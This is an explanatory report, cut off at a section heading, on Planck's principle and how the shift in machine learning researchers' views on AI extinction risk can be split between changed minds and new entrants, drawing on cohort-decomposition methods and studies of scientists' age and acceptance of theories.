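# Planck's Principle and AI Risk: Do Expert Views Change Through New Researchers or Changed Minds?

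## What is Planck's principle?

Planck's principle is the claim that opinion in a scientific field changes mainly because new people replace old ones, and much less because the people already there change their minds. It is named after the German physicist Max Planck (1858–1947), who began quantum theory by introducing the energy quantum in 1900. Late in life Planck wrote a short memoir, *A Scientific Autobiography*, which was published in English after his death in *Scientific Autobiography and Other Papers* (1949). In it he remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents "eventually die" and a new generation grows up familiar with it, not because the opponents are convinced.

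The English translation is blunter than the German. The original, which Today in Science History's *Max Planck Quotes on Truth* prints beside the translation, uses the verb *pflegt* to describe what usually happens, and the opponents die out "gradually". In another passage, which the University of St Andrews' *Quotations* page credits to the same volume, Planck wrote that an innovation rarely wins over its opponents one by one, and that Saul, the New Testament persecutor of Christians who became one himself, rarely becomes Paul. Both passages describe what usually happens, so they allow for exceptions and could be checked by counting cases.

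### The quarrel over heat

Planck's memoir ties the saying to a quarrel about thermodynamics, the physics of heat, that was older than the disputes over quantum mechanics. Popular accounts often get this origin wrong. For example, the American radio station Cape, Coast & Islands NPR (2019), in *Study: Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, traced the saying to Planck's frustration with colleagues who resisted quantum mechanics, especially Albert Einstein. The historian of physics Martin Klein (1966), in *Thermodynamics and Quanta in Planck's Work*, shows that their early roles were closer to the reverse. By 1910 Einstein was arguing that light consists of separate particles of energy, and Planck thought Einstein was throwing out too much.

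Planck had learned thermodynamics from the writings of Rudolf Clausius, who first clearly distinguished its two laws. The first law is that the total amount of energy never changes. The second gives natural processes a direction, since heat flows by itself only from hot bodies to cold ones. Planck restated the second law more strongly, saying that nothing can completely reverse the conduction of heat. A refrigerator moves heat from cold to hot, but it uses up work and so leaves a change somewhere else. Planck used entropy to measure this irreversibility, because the total entropy of all the bodies involved rises in every natural process.

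A rival school, the Energeticists, led by the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald and the physicist Georg Helm, saw no need for this. They held that heat passing from a high temperature to a low one was just like a weight sinking from a greater height to a smaller one. If the analogy holds, irreversibility is a side issue and there is no absolute zero, since only differences in temperature, like differences in height, can be measured. Planck replied that the two processes are fundamentally different. Without friction, a sinking weight can lift an equal weight to the height it came from with no loss, whereas heat that has leaked into a cold body cannot be restored to the hotter one in this way.

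Planck thought his proof conclusive, but by his account he could not get a hearing against the authority of Ostwald, Helm and the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach. Ludwig Boltzmann's atomic theory settled the matter. Boltzmann defined a quantity for any gas, H, that falls over time. If the negative of H is taken as the entropy, the rise of entropy follows from how atoms move and collide. Physicists then accepted the distinction Planck had argued for, but for reasons unrelated to his arguments, and he judged his own part in the victory "entirely superfluous". The famous sentence comes two pages later, as the lesson he drew from the episode.

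This lesson fits oddly with Planck's own account, in which a better argument of a different kind changed opinion. He names no opponent whose death mattered and no younger physicists who made the difference. Boltzmann, the new theory's champion, was nine years older than Ostwald, and one of Boltzmann's sharpest critics was Planck's young pupil Ernst Zermelo. Planck himself opposed Boltzmann for years before changing his mind. He had held that entropy always rises, while Boltzmann held that it is only overwhelmingly likely to. Klein describes how in 1900 Planck, then forty-two, needed a theoretical basis for his new formula for heat radiation and, after everything else had failed, took up the statistical methods he had rejected. That step led to the energy quantum.

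Planck may also have had more influence at the time than he remembered. Einstein (1913), in *Max Planck as Scientist*, thought that Planck's polemical 1896 article against energetics had undoubtedly had a significant influence on people working in the area. Einstein was writing a tribute, so his praise should be discounted somewhat, but he was also writing decades closer to the events than Planck was in his memoir. Whether or not Planck's story fits his principle, one anecdote can't establish or refute a general claim about science.

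### Kuhn, Samuelson and the funerals

The saying became known well beyond thermodynamics largely through the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who quoted it in his account of how one scientific framework replaces another. Kuhn called such a framework a paradigm, meaning the problems, methods and model solutions that a scientific community shares. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he wrote that the first people to see past the old paradigm are usually "so young or so new" to the field that practice has committed them less deeply to its rules. He then asked how those few convert everyone else. According to *Kuhn on Paradigm Shifts*, a set of teaching notes from Michigan Tech, he compared the change to a religious conversion that logic alone cannot fully explain.

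Kuhn also supplied something that Planck had left out, a mechanism for the second half of the sentence. After a revolution, he argued, authors have to rewrite the textbooks, and the rewritten books hide the fact that a revolution took place. They present earlier scientists as having worked all along on the problems that the new theory solves. A student who learns from such a book takes in the new theory as simply what the science is. Nobody has to talk her out of the old one, because she never held it. (How many revolutions really went as Kuhn described remains in dispute; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* records disagreement over whether there have been any in his strict sense.)

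The version most people know, that science advances funeral by funeral, is not Planck's wording. Garson O'Toole (2017), in *Adage: Science makes progress funeral by funeral*, traced it to the economist Paul Samuelson, who used it in 1975 and credited Planck. In his 1976 textbook, Samuelson applied it to the spread of John Maynard Keynes's ideas, remarking that new ideas need a generation to become conventional wisdom. The science writer Laura Spinney (2016) interprets it differently in her *Economist* article *In death, there is life*. For her, the point is presumably that the death of a dominant figure frees people with other views to make their case, and perhaps also shifts funding.

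### Three claims in one sentence

Samuelson's reading and Spinney's are different claims about the world, and Kuhn's remark about the young and the new is different again. Planck's sentence is loose enough to carry all of them:

- Older scientists resist new ideas more than younger ones do. Call this the age claim.
- Fields change mostly because their membership changes. This is the turnover claim, and it is what "Planck's principle" means in the strict sense.
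- Established leaders keep newcomers and their ideas out. This is the gatekeeping claim, and it echoes Planck's complaint about the authority of Ostwald, Helm and Mach.

They are not always true or false together, as an invented example shows. In a field of 100 earthquake scientists, half are under fifty and half are over, and at the start none of them accepts a new theory.

Suppose first that for ten years nobody joins or leaves the field, and the journals publish good papers on either side. At the end, 40 of the 50 younger researchers accept the theory, and 15 of the 50 older ones do. The age claim is true of this field, but acceptance has risen from zero to 55 per cent entirely through persuasion, and nobody has been shut out.

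In another version of the decade, nobody who stays in the field changes their mind, whatever their age. Thirty of its 100 members, some aged 30 and some 60, leave for other work. Thirty people with the same spread of ages, already convinced of the theory, join from a neighbouring science. Acceptance rises from zero to 30 per cent entirely through turnover, even though older researchers are no more resistant than younger ones and the field's leaders welcome the newcomers.

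Or suppose that the two most powerful professors, one aged forty and the other seventy, block every job application and every paper from outsiders who favour the theory, and no newcomer gets in. Inside the field, ten of the younger fifty and ten of the older fifty accept the theory because of their own measurements. Gatekeeping is real in this case, but acceptance still reaches 20 per cent, age makes no difference to it, and turnover contributes nothing.

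The distinction matters because people often cite evidence for one claim as support for another. Historians and sociologists who compare the ages of a theory's early and late adopters are testing the age claim. Economists who study what happens to a field after a star scientist dies are mostly testing the gatekeeping claim. Neither kind of study directly measures how much of a field's change of opinion came from new members.

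The age claim is also ambiguous. Kuhn wrote "so young *or* so new", which distinguishes a person's age from their time in a field. A physicist who moves into biology at fifty is old but new, with no career invested in the ideas that biologists are arguing over. If such people accept new theories readily, then resistance comes from years of commitment, and age only appears to cause it because the two normally go together.

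### Conversion and turnover

Expert views in a field can change through conversion or turnover. Conversion is a change of view by someone already in the field. Kuhn gave the word religious overtones, but here it includes moderately raising or lowering an estimate after reading a paper. Turnover, which sociologists also call cohort replacement, is change in who belongs to the field, through entry and exit. Between any two dates, people can be divided into stayers, leavers and entrants. Stayers belong to the field at both dates and are the only people who can convert. Leavers belong only at the first date and entrants only at the second, and together they make up turnover.

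A field's membership can change without anyone dying. People retire, change jobs or move to other subjects. In a young, fast-growing field, new arrivals matter more than departures. If 100 newcomers join a field of 100 people, half of its members are new, even though nobody has left.

A cohort is a set of people who entered a field, or were born, in the same period. Members of a cohort tend to have read the same textbooks and argued about the same results while forming their views, so they may differ from earlier and later cohorts for the rest of their careers. A period effect, by contrast, reaches everyone in the field at about the same time, whenever they entered. A striking experimental result, a war, or the release of a product that millions of people start using can cause one. Among people who stay in the field, a period effect shows up as conversion. The two are different, though, because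 the same event can also change who enters the field and what they believe on arrival, and people also convert one at a time for private reasons.

### Why the question arises for AI risk

Machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems that learn from data, has produced nearly all of today's prominent AI. Some machine learning researchers think the technology could end very badly. In this report, "AI risk" means the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, in which people lose the ability to decide their own future. The term doesn't include other harms, such as biased decisions, fraud and lost jobs, unless the text names them, though some of these are already happening.

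Machine learning researchers' opinions on the risk of human extinction from AI matter because there is so little other evidence. Aviation regulators can estimate risk from past crashes, but there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Governments deciding whether to test, license or restrict powerful systems, and voters deciding how worried to be, therefore have to rely on judgement. The people who build the systems seem the natural ones to ask, and researchers have surveyed them on the question since 2016. It is doubtful that skill in building AI systems brings skill in forecasting their effects on the world, and governments that rely on these answers should keep that in mind. But ministers and journalists do cite the surveys, and people can easily mistake a change in the answers for new evidence about the danger itself.

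The significance of a change in expert views on AI risk depends on how it happened. If people who knew the arguments and had dismissed them later took them seriously, something changed their minds, and one can ask what it was and whether it was a good reason. If instead many people who were already worried joined the field, average concern could rise even if no sceptic had found a reason to reconsider. An influx of unworried newcomers could also hide many changes of mind among established researchers.

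Planck was writing about a scientific truth, long after physicists had come to agree with him about heat and entropy. AI risk, by contrast, is the probability of something that has not happened, and researchers disagree widely about how large it is. Even if new researchers were changing the field's opinion in the way Planck described, that would show how the opinion spread but not that it was right.

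The remaining question is whether machine learning researchers' views on AI risk have changed over roughly a decade because new people entered the field or because people already in it changed their minds.

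## How can a shift in a field's opinion be divided between changed minds and new people?

Suppose researchers ask everyone in a field the same question on two dates. Each answer is a number, such as the percentage chance of some event, and the average rises. If the researchers also know who stayed, left and joined, they can divide the rise exactly between conversion and turnover using only averages.

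### An exact split

Call the field's mean answer M0 at the first date and M1 at the second. The stayers average A0 at the first date and A1 at the second. The leavers average L0 at the first date, and the entrants average E1 at the second. Stayers make up a share s0 of the field at the first date and s1 at the second, so the two means are

M0 = s0 × A0 + (1 − s0) × L0

M1 = s1 × A1 + (1 − s1) × E1

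It helps to rewrite each mean as a distance from the stayers' view. At the first date the leavers pull the mean away from the stayers, and at the second date the entrants do:

M0 = A0 − (1 − s0)(A0 − L0)

M1 = A1 + (1 − s1)(E1 − A1)

Subtracting M0 from M1 gives

M1 − M0 = (A1 − A0) + (1 − s1)(E1 − A1) + (1 − s0)(A0 − L0)

The term A1 − A0 is conversion, the change in the stayers' average. The term with E1 is entry, which is the entrants' share of the new field times the entrants' average minus the stayers' average at that date. The term with L0 is exit, which is the leavers' share of the old field times the stayers' average minus the leavers' average at the earlier date. If the leavers' average was above the stayers', exit lowers the field's mean.

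A hypothetical field has 10,000 researchers who estimate the chance of some disaster. Over several years, 2,000 of them leave and 12,000 others join.

| | Members, first date | Mean estimate | Members, second date | Mean estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 8,000 | 10% | 8,000 | 14% |
| Leavers | 2,000 | 8% | – | – |
| Entrants | – | – | 12,000 | 18% |
| Whole field | 10,000 | 9.6% | 20,000 | 16.4% |

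Most of the 6.8-point rise in the mean comes from changed minds, even though most members of the new field are entrants. The stayers went from 10 to 14 per cent, which contributes 4.0 points. Entrants make up 60 per cent of the new field and are 4 points above the stayers, so their entry contributes 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 points. Leavers made up 20 per cent of the old field and were 2 points below the stayers, so their exit contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points.

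If the entrants average 14 per cent, as the stayers do by then, the field's mean is 14 per cent with or without them. Entry therefore contributes nothing to the shift, although three-fifths of the field is new. If the entrants average 8 per cent instead, entry subtracts 3.6 points. The field's mean then rises by only 0.8 points, even though 8,000 people have raised their estimates by an average of 4 points.

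The identity is a form of accounting and does not show how or why individual views changed. Conversion is a net figure, so the stayers' 4-point rise could mean that all 8,000 moved up by 4 points, or that 800 of them moved from 10 to 50 per cent while the rest did not change. Each change is also assigned to the group in which it appears. If newcomers persuaded the stayers, the result counts as conversion, although it would not have happened without turnover. If someone changed her mind while working in another profession and then joined the field, her change counts as entry.

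### Compared with whom?

Other ways of dividing the shift can give very different answers from the same data. The most important choice is whom to compare the newcomers with. The identity above compares them with the stayers' views at the second date. In *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change*, Keskintürk (2026) derives a split that uses the first date as its baseline. It has a composition term for changes in each group's size, a within-group term that weights each group's change of view by its old share, and an interaction term for groups whose size and views both change.

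For the invented field, the within-group term is 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 points, the composition term is 5.2, and the interaction is −1.6, because the stayers' share of the field shrank while their estimates rose. The total is still 6.8 points, but composition now seems to account for about three-quarters of it, whereas entry and exit together accounted for 2.8 points before. The composition term would be 2.8 points even if the entrants held exactly the stayers' view, at 14 per cent.

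Both calculations are correct. Keskintürk's split suits groups such as birth cohorts in a national population, whose shares change slowly and for which the interaction is usually tiny. In a field that doubles in size within a few years, the interaction is large, and there is no natural way to assign it to conversion or turnover. Comparing entrants with present-day stayers avoids this problem and shows how different the field's mean would be today without the newcomers. That is close to what Planck's principle is about. If newcomers merely agree with older colleagues who have already changed their minds, then the opponents were persuaded, contrary to the principle.

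Economists faced the same problem when they asked whether an industry becomes more productive because its firms improve or because better firms replace worse ones. In *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, Melitz and Polanec (2012) split productivity growth in Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000 among surviving, entering and exiting firms. They compared their method with others and estimated that the others' bias in measuring the effects of entry and exit was as large as 10 percentage points of productivity growth over the five years.

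### Why medians don't add up

The identity works for means but not for medians. This is a problem because researchers who survey people about small or uncertain probabilities often report the median, so that a few very high answers don't dominate the result.

A field's median cannot be calculated from the sizes and medians of its groups alone. If three stayers answer 1, 5 and 5 per cent and three entrants answer 5, 10 and 10, the stayers' median is 5, the entrants' is 10, and the median of all six is 5. If the stayers instead answer 5, 5 and 10 and the entrants 10, 10 and 10, the group medians are still 5 and 10, but the median of all six is 10.

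A change in a proportion can be divided exactly, because a proportion is a mean of zeros and ones. An analyst who distrusts the mean risk estimate can therefore measure the share of the field that puts the risk at 10 per cent or more, and divide the change in that share into the parts due to people changing their minds, entering the field and leaving it.

### How fast can a field turn over?

Entry can only move a field's mean quickly if the newcomers are numerous or very different from the people already there. How numerous they are depends on two rates. Suppose a fraction e of the original members leaves each year and doesn't come back, while the field as a whole grows by a fraction g a year after counting both arrivals and departures. After t years the number of original members has been multiplied by (1 − e) t times, and the size of the field by (1 + g) t times. The original members' share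 is therefore

((1 − e) / (1 + g))^t

If 5 per cent of a field's members leave each year and the field grows by 20 per cent a year, 31 per cent of its members after five years will have been there at the start. If 3 per cent leave each year and the field does not grow, the figure is 86 per cent. The original members become a minority after about three years in the growing field and after about twenty-three in the static one.

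These shares limit what newcomers can do. To raise the static field's mean by 5 points in five years through entry alone, the newcomers would have to average about 35 points above the stayers. In the growing field a gap of about 7 points would be enough. Planck's generations of physicists belonged to something more like the static field, where replacement is slow and waiting for funerals takes a career. In a field that grows by a fifth every year, turnover can do in five years what would otherwise take decades. (The formula takes e as constant. If members who have survived their first few years rarely leave, the original group will shrink more slowly than this.)

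### Asking different people each time

Nobody has a full record of what every member of a field thinks, so researchers usually rely on repeated cross-sections, asking a fresh sample the same question at each date. Two such surveys of the invented field would find means of about 9.6 and 16.4 per cent, but would not show how much of the rise came from changed minds and how much from new people. The means would be the same if everyone who stayed kept an estimate of 9.6 per cent and the entrants averaged 21, or if stayers and entrants alike ended at 16.4.

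If researchers ask people in the second sample when they joined the field, they can separate entrants from stayers and estimate the entry term directly, which is 2.4 points in the example. The remaining 4.4 points are the gap between the stayers' mean now and the whole field's mean before (14 − 9.6), which combines conversion with exit. Researchers can't separate these two effects, because nobody knew at the time of the first survey which respondents would leave, but they can bound the effect of exit. If a fifth of the old field has left, and leavers differed from stayers by no more than 5 points, exit accounts for at most 1 point in either direction.

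Sociologists developed this approach for whole populations, using year of birth where a study of a profession would use year of entry. In *The Cohort as a Concept in Social Change* (1965), the demographer Norman Ryder argued that a society can change considerably without any individual in it changing, as people die and others come of age. He called this process "demographic metabolism". The encyclopedia entry *Cohort Change* relates the phrase to how social change depends on who makes up the population. Ryder proposed studying the process by comparing "cohort careers", the paths that different cohorts follow as they age. Fosse, in *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, describes this comparison as central to Ryder's approach.

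Researchers can separate changed minds from new people without interviewing anyone twice. People aged 20 to 24 in a 1973 survey and people aged 25 to 29 in a 1978 survey are different samples of the same birth cohort. If the cohort's average answer has changed, then, sampling error aside, some of its members have changed their minds.

In 1989, the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh described a simple way to calculate the two contributions. It uses a regression, a statistical formula that predicts each person's answer from the survey year and their year of birth. As an invented example, suppose that support for a policy rises by 0.2 points a year within each birth cohort and is 0.5 points higher for each later year of birth. If the average respondent in 2020 was born eight years later than the average respondent in 2010, individual change contributes 10 × 0.2 = 2 points over the decade, and cohort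 replacement contributes 8 × 0.5 = 4 points.

*Where does social change come from?* (Firebaugh, 1992) divided the change in Americans' attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988 into individual change and population turnover. It used the General Social Survey (GSS), which has asked samples of American adults many of the same questions since 1972. Both individual change and turnover contributed substantially to the move away from traditional attitudes. Turnover consistently moved attitudes in one direction, while individual change was erratic from survey to survey.

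The pattern also held on subjects other than gender. Davis's *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau* separated "conversion" (changed minds) from "replacement" (new people) in 42 GSS questions between 1972 and 1989, on subjects from crime to religion. Replacement made opinion more liberal in 88 per cent of the comparisons, by small amounts that accumulated. Conversion was as likely to make opinion more conservative as more liberal. In the late 1970s, for example, conversion lowered support for allowing a communist to make a public speech by about 4 points and replacement raised it by about 3, so overall support hardly changed.

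Davis also found a real case resembling the invented field whose entrants agree with everyone else. The average contribution of replacement fell by almost half, from about 2.6 points over the first five-year step to about 1.4 over the last. Turnover had barely slowed, but the newcomers had changed. Among Americans born before 1946, each later decade of birth was about five points more liberal, but people born after 1946 were on average no more liberal than those born just before them.

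Similar shifts in overall opinion can come from different mixes of change within cohorts and turnover. Keskintürk uses the GSS question on laws against interracial marriage as an illustration. Support for such laws fell by 4.5 points between the early and late 1970s, with change within cohorts accounting for slightly more than half of the fall. It fell by another 4.7 points between the late 1970s and early 1980s, nearly all of it due to turnover.

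Keskintürk assumes that, within each cohort, people's views don't affect whether they enter, leave or answer the survey. These methods all rely on an assumption of this kind, which is safer for a nation than for a profession. Few Americans emigrate because of what they think about interracial marriage, but researchers can quit a field because of what they think of it. Suppose 100 people join a field in the same year, and half put some risk at 20 per cent and half at zero. If 25 of the worried ones leave, the cohort's mean drops from 10 per cent to 6.7. A survey of those who remain will then seem to show people becoming less worried, though nobody has changed their mind.

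Selective answering causes the same problem. Gummer (2019), in *Assessing Trends and Decomposing Change in Nonresponse Bias*, warns that analysts can mistake a shift in who responds for a shift in what people think. His results for the American and German general social surveys are fairly reassuring about age, since the bias in the samples' age make-up stayed low and roughly stable between 1980 and 2012. Researchers can check ages against a census, but they have no such record of the opinions of people who didn't reply.

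### Age, period and cohort

Even a perfect measurement of how many people changed their minds would not show why they did. People's answers might depend on their age, on the year of the survey (a period effect), or on when they were born (a cohort effect). Because birth year is the survey year minus age, no survey can vary one of these while holding the other two fixed.

Suppose that surveys in 2010 and 2020 both find that estimates of AI risk are half a point lower for each extra year of age, and that people born in any given year give the same average answer both times. One explanation is that nobody changes their mind, and people born each year are half a point more worried than those born the year before. Another is that everyone's worry falls by half a point a year as they age, while events raise it by the same amount. Both explanations fit the surveys, but if the events stopped, each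 person's estimate would hold steady under the first and begin to fall under the second.

The same problem arises within a profession, where years since joining replace age and year of joining replaces year of birth. Researchers may grow calmer as their careers settle, or those who joined in a given year may have been calm from the start.

Rodgers raised this difficulty against Firebaugh's method in 1990. Davis concedes that the design can't tell ageing from period effects, and doubts that any "statistical hocus pocus" can, but he points out that it can still distinguish people changing their minds from new people replacing old ones. In the example, net conversion is zero under both explanations, which differ only in why it is zero. A sudden jump in a single year, at all ages at once, is visible under either explanation, so a striking event is easier to identify than a steady trend. To separate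 the two effects in a steady trend, analysts need outside information, such as a direct measure of what people read or experienced.

### Asking the same people again

A panel measures conversion directly, by asking the same people the same question twice. If its organisers record who has left the field, they can also calculate the exit term. Estimating the entry term requires a separate sample of newcomers, because the panel includes only people who were in the field at the start.

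People's answers in a panel survey can change because they answer carelessly, misread questions or are in a different mood. Someone who says yes in 2008 and no in 2010 may have changed their mind, or may say yes again in 2012. Asking a third time can distinguish the two. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used this approach for 183 GSS questions, with panels whose members answered three times over four years between 2006 and 2014. If changes of mind last, a person's second answer should predict the third much better than the first answer does. If answers only vary around a settled view, the first and second should predict the third equally well. The test estimates the weight of the second answer relative to the first, which is 0.5 when answers only vary around a settled view and approaches 1 when changes last.

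One survey question was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 switched answers between the first and second interviews. If all the switches had been noise, about half of those people, 129, should have given the new answer again at the third interview, but 147 did. This is evidence of lasting change in about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, although more than 11 per cent had seemed to change their minds.

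Kiley and Vaisey found a similar pattern for most of the other questions. They found no sign of lasting change on 75 of the 183 questions, and on the rest they found it in at most 5 per cent of people. They conclude that American adults' attitudes are mostly settled, and that much cultural change must come from one generation replacing another.

The exceptions included all six questions about gay rights, which showed lasting change at a time when prominent politicians were publicly changing their positions. Opinion on legalising marijuana also shifted a lot in those years, but mainly through cohort replacement. The largest effect was on confidence in the leaders of the executive branch. It was significant only in the 2008–2012 panel, in which the president changed between the first and second interviews, so the same wording referred to different leaders. Questions about the risk from AI are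 similar, since the AI that respondents have in mind is different each time they are asked.

The test detects only people who change relative to one another, so these results don't show that period effects are rare. If every stayer in the invented field had moved up by 4 points, the formula's constant term would have absorbed the shift, and the field would have looked settled despite 4 points of conversion. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this, and also note that taking part in a panel may itself make people more consistent or push them into forming a view. Four years is also a short time, and *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) contrasts the finding with growing evidence from longer panels that attitudes do shift after major life transitions.

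The results offer limited support for the idea that people's views harden as they get older. Of the 108 questions with some sign of lasting change, 86 showed no consistent difference by age. The other 22 showed a fairly consistent difference, with younger respondents changing more on 14 and older respondents changing more on eight. For a few questions, including general political outlook and whether most people can be trusted, all the evidence of lasting change came from people aged thirty or under.

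## Do older scientists resist new theories more than younger ones?

Scholars quoted Planck's saying for decades before anyone tested it by counting cases. The footnotes of Diamond's *Age and the Acceptance of Cliometrics* (1980) list more than a dozen authors who had cited it, only two of them with disapproval. To test the age claim, a researcher picks a theory, lists people who were working when it appeared, and checks whether those who accepted it were younger than those who didn't. The few studies that have done this suggest that age matters much less than the saying implies, and in one famous case older scientists accepted the theory first.

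### Darwin's contemporaries

Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. In 1978 the philosopher of science David Hull, with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond, published an article in *Science* on how quickly scientists of different ages accepted that species evolve.

Later writers have drawn opposite conclusions from the study. According to Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, it followed the written opinions of 78 scientists from 1859 to 1869 and found that age had no influence. Others cite it as confirming Planck's principle because it found an age difference of about ten years.

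Age can have only a weak influence on whether scientists accept a theory, even when those who accept it are on average ten years younger than those who reject it. Suppose a group is split evenly between accepters and rejecters, with this ten-year gap. Each half's average age is then five years from the group's average, which contributes 5² = 25 to the variance of age. If ages within each half have a standard deviation of 15 years, they contribute another 15² = 225. The split between accepters and rejecters therefore accounts for 25/250, or a tenth, of the variance in age. The relation is symmetrical, so age also accounts for a tenth of the variance in acceptance.

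A tenth is small but not quite negligible. If the ages in each half follow a bell curve, a scientist ten years younger than average has a 61 per cent chance of accepting the theory, and one ten years older has a 39 per cent chance. Someone who guessed each person's view from these odds would do better than chance but still be wrong about four times in ten.

### Economic historians and their statistics

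Cliometrics, the use of economic theory and statistics to study history, divided economic historians from the late 1950s. The age claim should be especially likely to hold here, because older historians had a reason besides stubbornness to hold back. A historian who spends two years learning statistics at thirty can use the skill for three decades, while one who does so at sixty may have only a few years left to benefit. Economists call this kind of learning an investment in human capital, and Diamond notes that human capital theory seems to predict slower acceptance with age.

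Diamond classified economic historians as cliometricians or non-cliometricians, stopping at the 117th person for "no special reason." He then used a logit model, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes, to test how well year of birth predicted the classification. Year of birth was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone was unlikely to produce the relationship, but it explained less than 10 per cent of the variance in acceptance of cliometrics.

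This test has two problems. The classification seems to record what people did more than what they thought, and a historian could admire cliometrics without being able to do it. Diamond also appears to have drawn his names from the Economic History Association's 1977 membership directory, about twenty years after the method took hold. That directory excluded anyone who had died or left the association by then.

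Diamond had tried the same test on marginal utility, the theory that the value of a good depends on the benefit of one more unit of it, but doubted the value of the result. It was hard to tell what year each economist accepted the theory, and the sample was small. The sample also included only people who had accepted the theory and were between four and thirty-four years old when it appeared in 1871, so it can't show whether older economists held out. Diamond also mentions an unpublished 1980 study by David Levy on the theory that rising wages cause inflation, whose results went against Planck's principle.

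### The moving continents

Plate tectonics is the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of large moving plates that carry the continents. Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* describes how the theory went from the fringe to total acceptance in about ten years, without its opponents having to die first.

The arithmetic of turnover makes it hard to explain this speed without conversion. If 3 per cent of earth scientists left the field each year and the field grew by 5 per cent a year, people who were there at the start would still make up 45 per cent of it after ten years. Had none of them changed their minds, acceptance could not have passed 55 per cent, even if every single newcomer believed the theory. (These rates are guesses, but the field would have had to turn over extraordinarily fast for newcomers alone to account for near-unanimity.)

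In 1988, Peter Messeri studied the ages of scientists who accepted plate tectonics. Sobchuk and Beheim (2025), in *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, summarise the evidence as showing that the theory gained acceptance without a change of generations, and that older scientists were more eager to adopt it than younger ones. They suggest that older scientists could hold unorthodox views with less risk because their jobs were more secure.

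This explanation makes sense given how uncertain the theory was at the time. *The “revolution” of Plate Tectonics* (2019), a memoir by a scientist who took part, recalls that many scientists adopted the model before anyone had demonstrated it, because it accounted well for their measurements overall. They set aside a few major observations that seemed to contradict it until they could find the reasons. Backing the theory early was therefore riskier for junior researchers, who might have lost their careers if it was wrong, than for professors with permanent posts, who would have lost some reputation.

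The memoir's author was at the start of his career, so young people did take part. But the case is strong evidence against a general law that scientists resist new theories more as they age. Plate tectonics is one of the clearest scientific revolutions, so if age reliably made scientists more resistant, the effect should have appeared there.

Apparent effects of age may also reflect other differences between scientists. *On the origin of continents* recounts how geologists in Europe and its colonies arrived at the idea deliberately, while North American geophysicists arrived at it later by accident. A scientist's view may have depended as much on where he worked and what he measured as on his age. If older scientists were concentrated in one of these communities, a simple comparison of ages would make an effect of geography or training look like an effect of age.

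### What the written record leaves out

These studies infer scientists' beliefs from their writing, so they can only classify those who left a written opinion. Those scientists tend to be prominent, and they may differ from the less prominent scientists who make up most of a field. In a sample of about a hundred, misclassifying a handful of people can also change the result noticeably.

Scientists can come to believe a theory before they first endorse it in print. If junior scientists keep quiet until they have a permanent post, they will seem to accept new theories late. Older scientists' early adoption of plate tectonics might partly reflect their greater freedom to speak. The bias can also run the other way, because older scientists who have stopped publishing may have been persuaded without leaving any sign of it.

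Death distorts the count in two opposite ways. One is that it can make older scientists look more resistant than they were. Suppose that, each year, 10 per cent of the scientists who don't yet accept a theory come to accept it, whatever their age. No younger scientists die over the next ten years, but 8 per cent of the older scientists who remain unpersuaded die each year. After ten years, 65 per cent of the younger group have accepted the theory, compared with 49 per cent of the older group. A historian who counts everyone who died unpersuaded as a resister will find an age effect that doesn't exist, because the older scientists were just as open to persuasion.

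The remedy is to calculate, for each year, what share of the living scientists who were not yet persuaded changed their minds. In the example, this share is 10 per cent in both groups, which is correct.

If the historian instead starts from a list of people still in the field, such as a directory of current members, the error can go the other way. If scientists who rejected the theory retired sooner than those who accepted it, perhaps because they found the field less and less congenial, the older generation looks more open-minded than it was. Selective departure distorts surveys of a cohort in the same way.

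### Who uses new ideas?

Studies of published papers avoid the problem of small numbers. *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2019) analysed the text of 20 million biomedical research articles and found that papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. Teams with a young first author and a more experienced last author were more likely to try out newer ideas than any other kind of team. In biomedicine, the first author has usually done most of the work, and the last author usually runs the laboratory.

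*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, by Cui, Wu and the sociologist James Evans, looked at all fields at once. It used a database of 241 million articles and concentrated on about a million scholars who had published at least ten papers over at least twenty years. Over a forty-year career, the average age of the works these scholars cited rose from eight years to twelve.

*The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (2008) found a similar pattern among professors, who began citing increasingly old literature at the age of 41.

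Across the million careers, career length explains about 90 per cent or more of the variance in the age of references in each of eleven fields. That figure describes averages over many thousands of people at each career stage, in which individual differences cancel out, so it supports the age claim less strongly than a comparison with Diamond's 10 per cent would suggest. For 4,677 of the scientists, Cui and his colleagues also fitted a model in which each person's references could age at a different rate. The average rate was 0.126 years per year of career, with a standard deviation between scientists of 0.191. If the rates follow a bell curve, then for about a quarter of scientists the references grew younger as their careers went on.

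The age of cited work also varies more between fields than between career stages. Computer scientists start their careers citing work that is 7.1 years old on average, and that average rises by 0.096 years with each year of their career. It would reach about 11 years after four decades. Mathematicians start at 12.7 years, so a computer scientist near retirement typically cites more recent work than a mathematician who has just begun.

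The average age of a scientist's references can also mislead because older scientists know more old papers. A researcher might cite 20 papers with an average age of six years early in her career, then later cite 20 equally recent papers plus four classics from thirty years ago. The average age of her references rises from six years to ten, although she cites as much recent work as before.

Milojević (2012), in *How are academic age, productivity and collaboration related to citing behavior of researchers?*, dealt with this by also calculating the share of very new papers among the fairly recent ones cited, which leaves out the classics. She confirmed that senior authors cite more old foundational work, but concluded that highly productive and highly collaborative scientists, regardless of age, seem to be advancing the research front. She also cautioned that such studies cover only people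 who still publish in the journals studied. If older scientists who have fallen behind move to minor journals or stop writing, they disappear from the data, and the remaining older scientists appear more up to date than their generation as a whole.

### Do older scientists fight new ideas?

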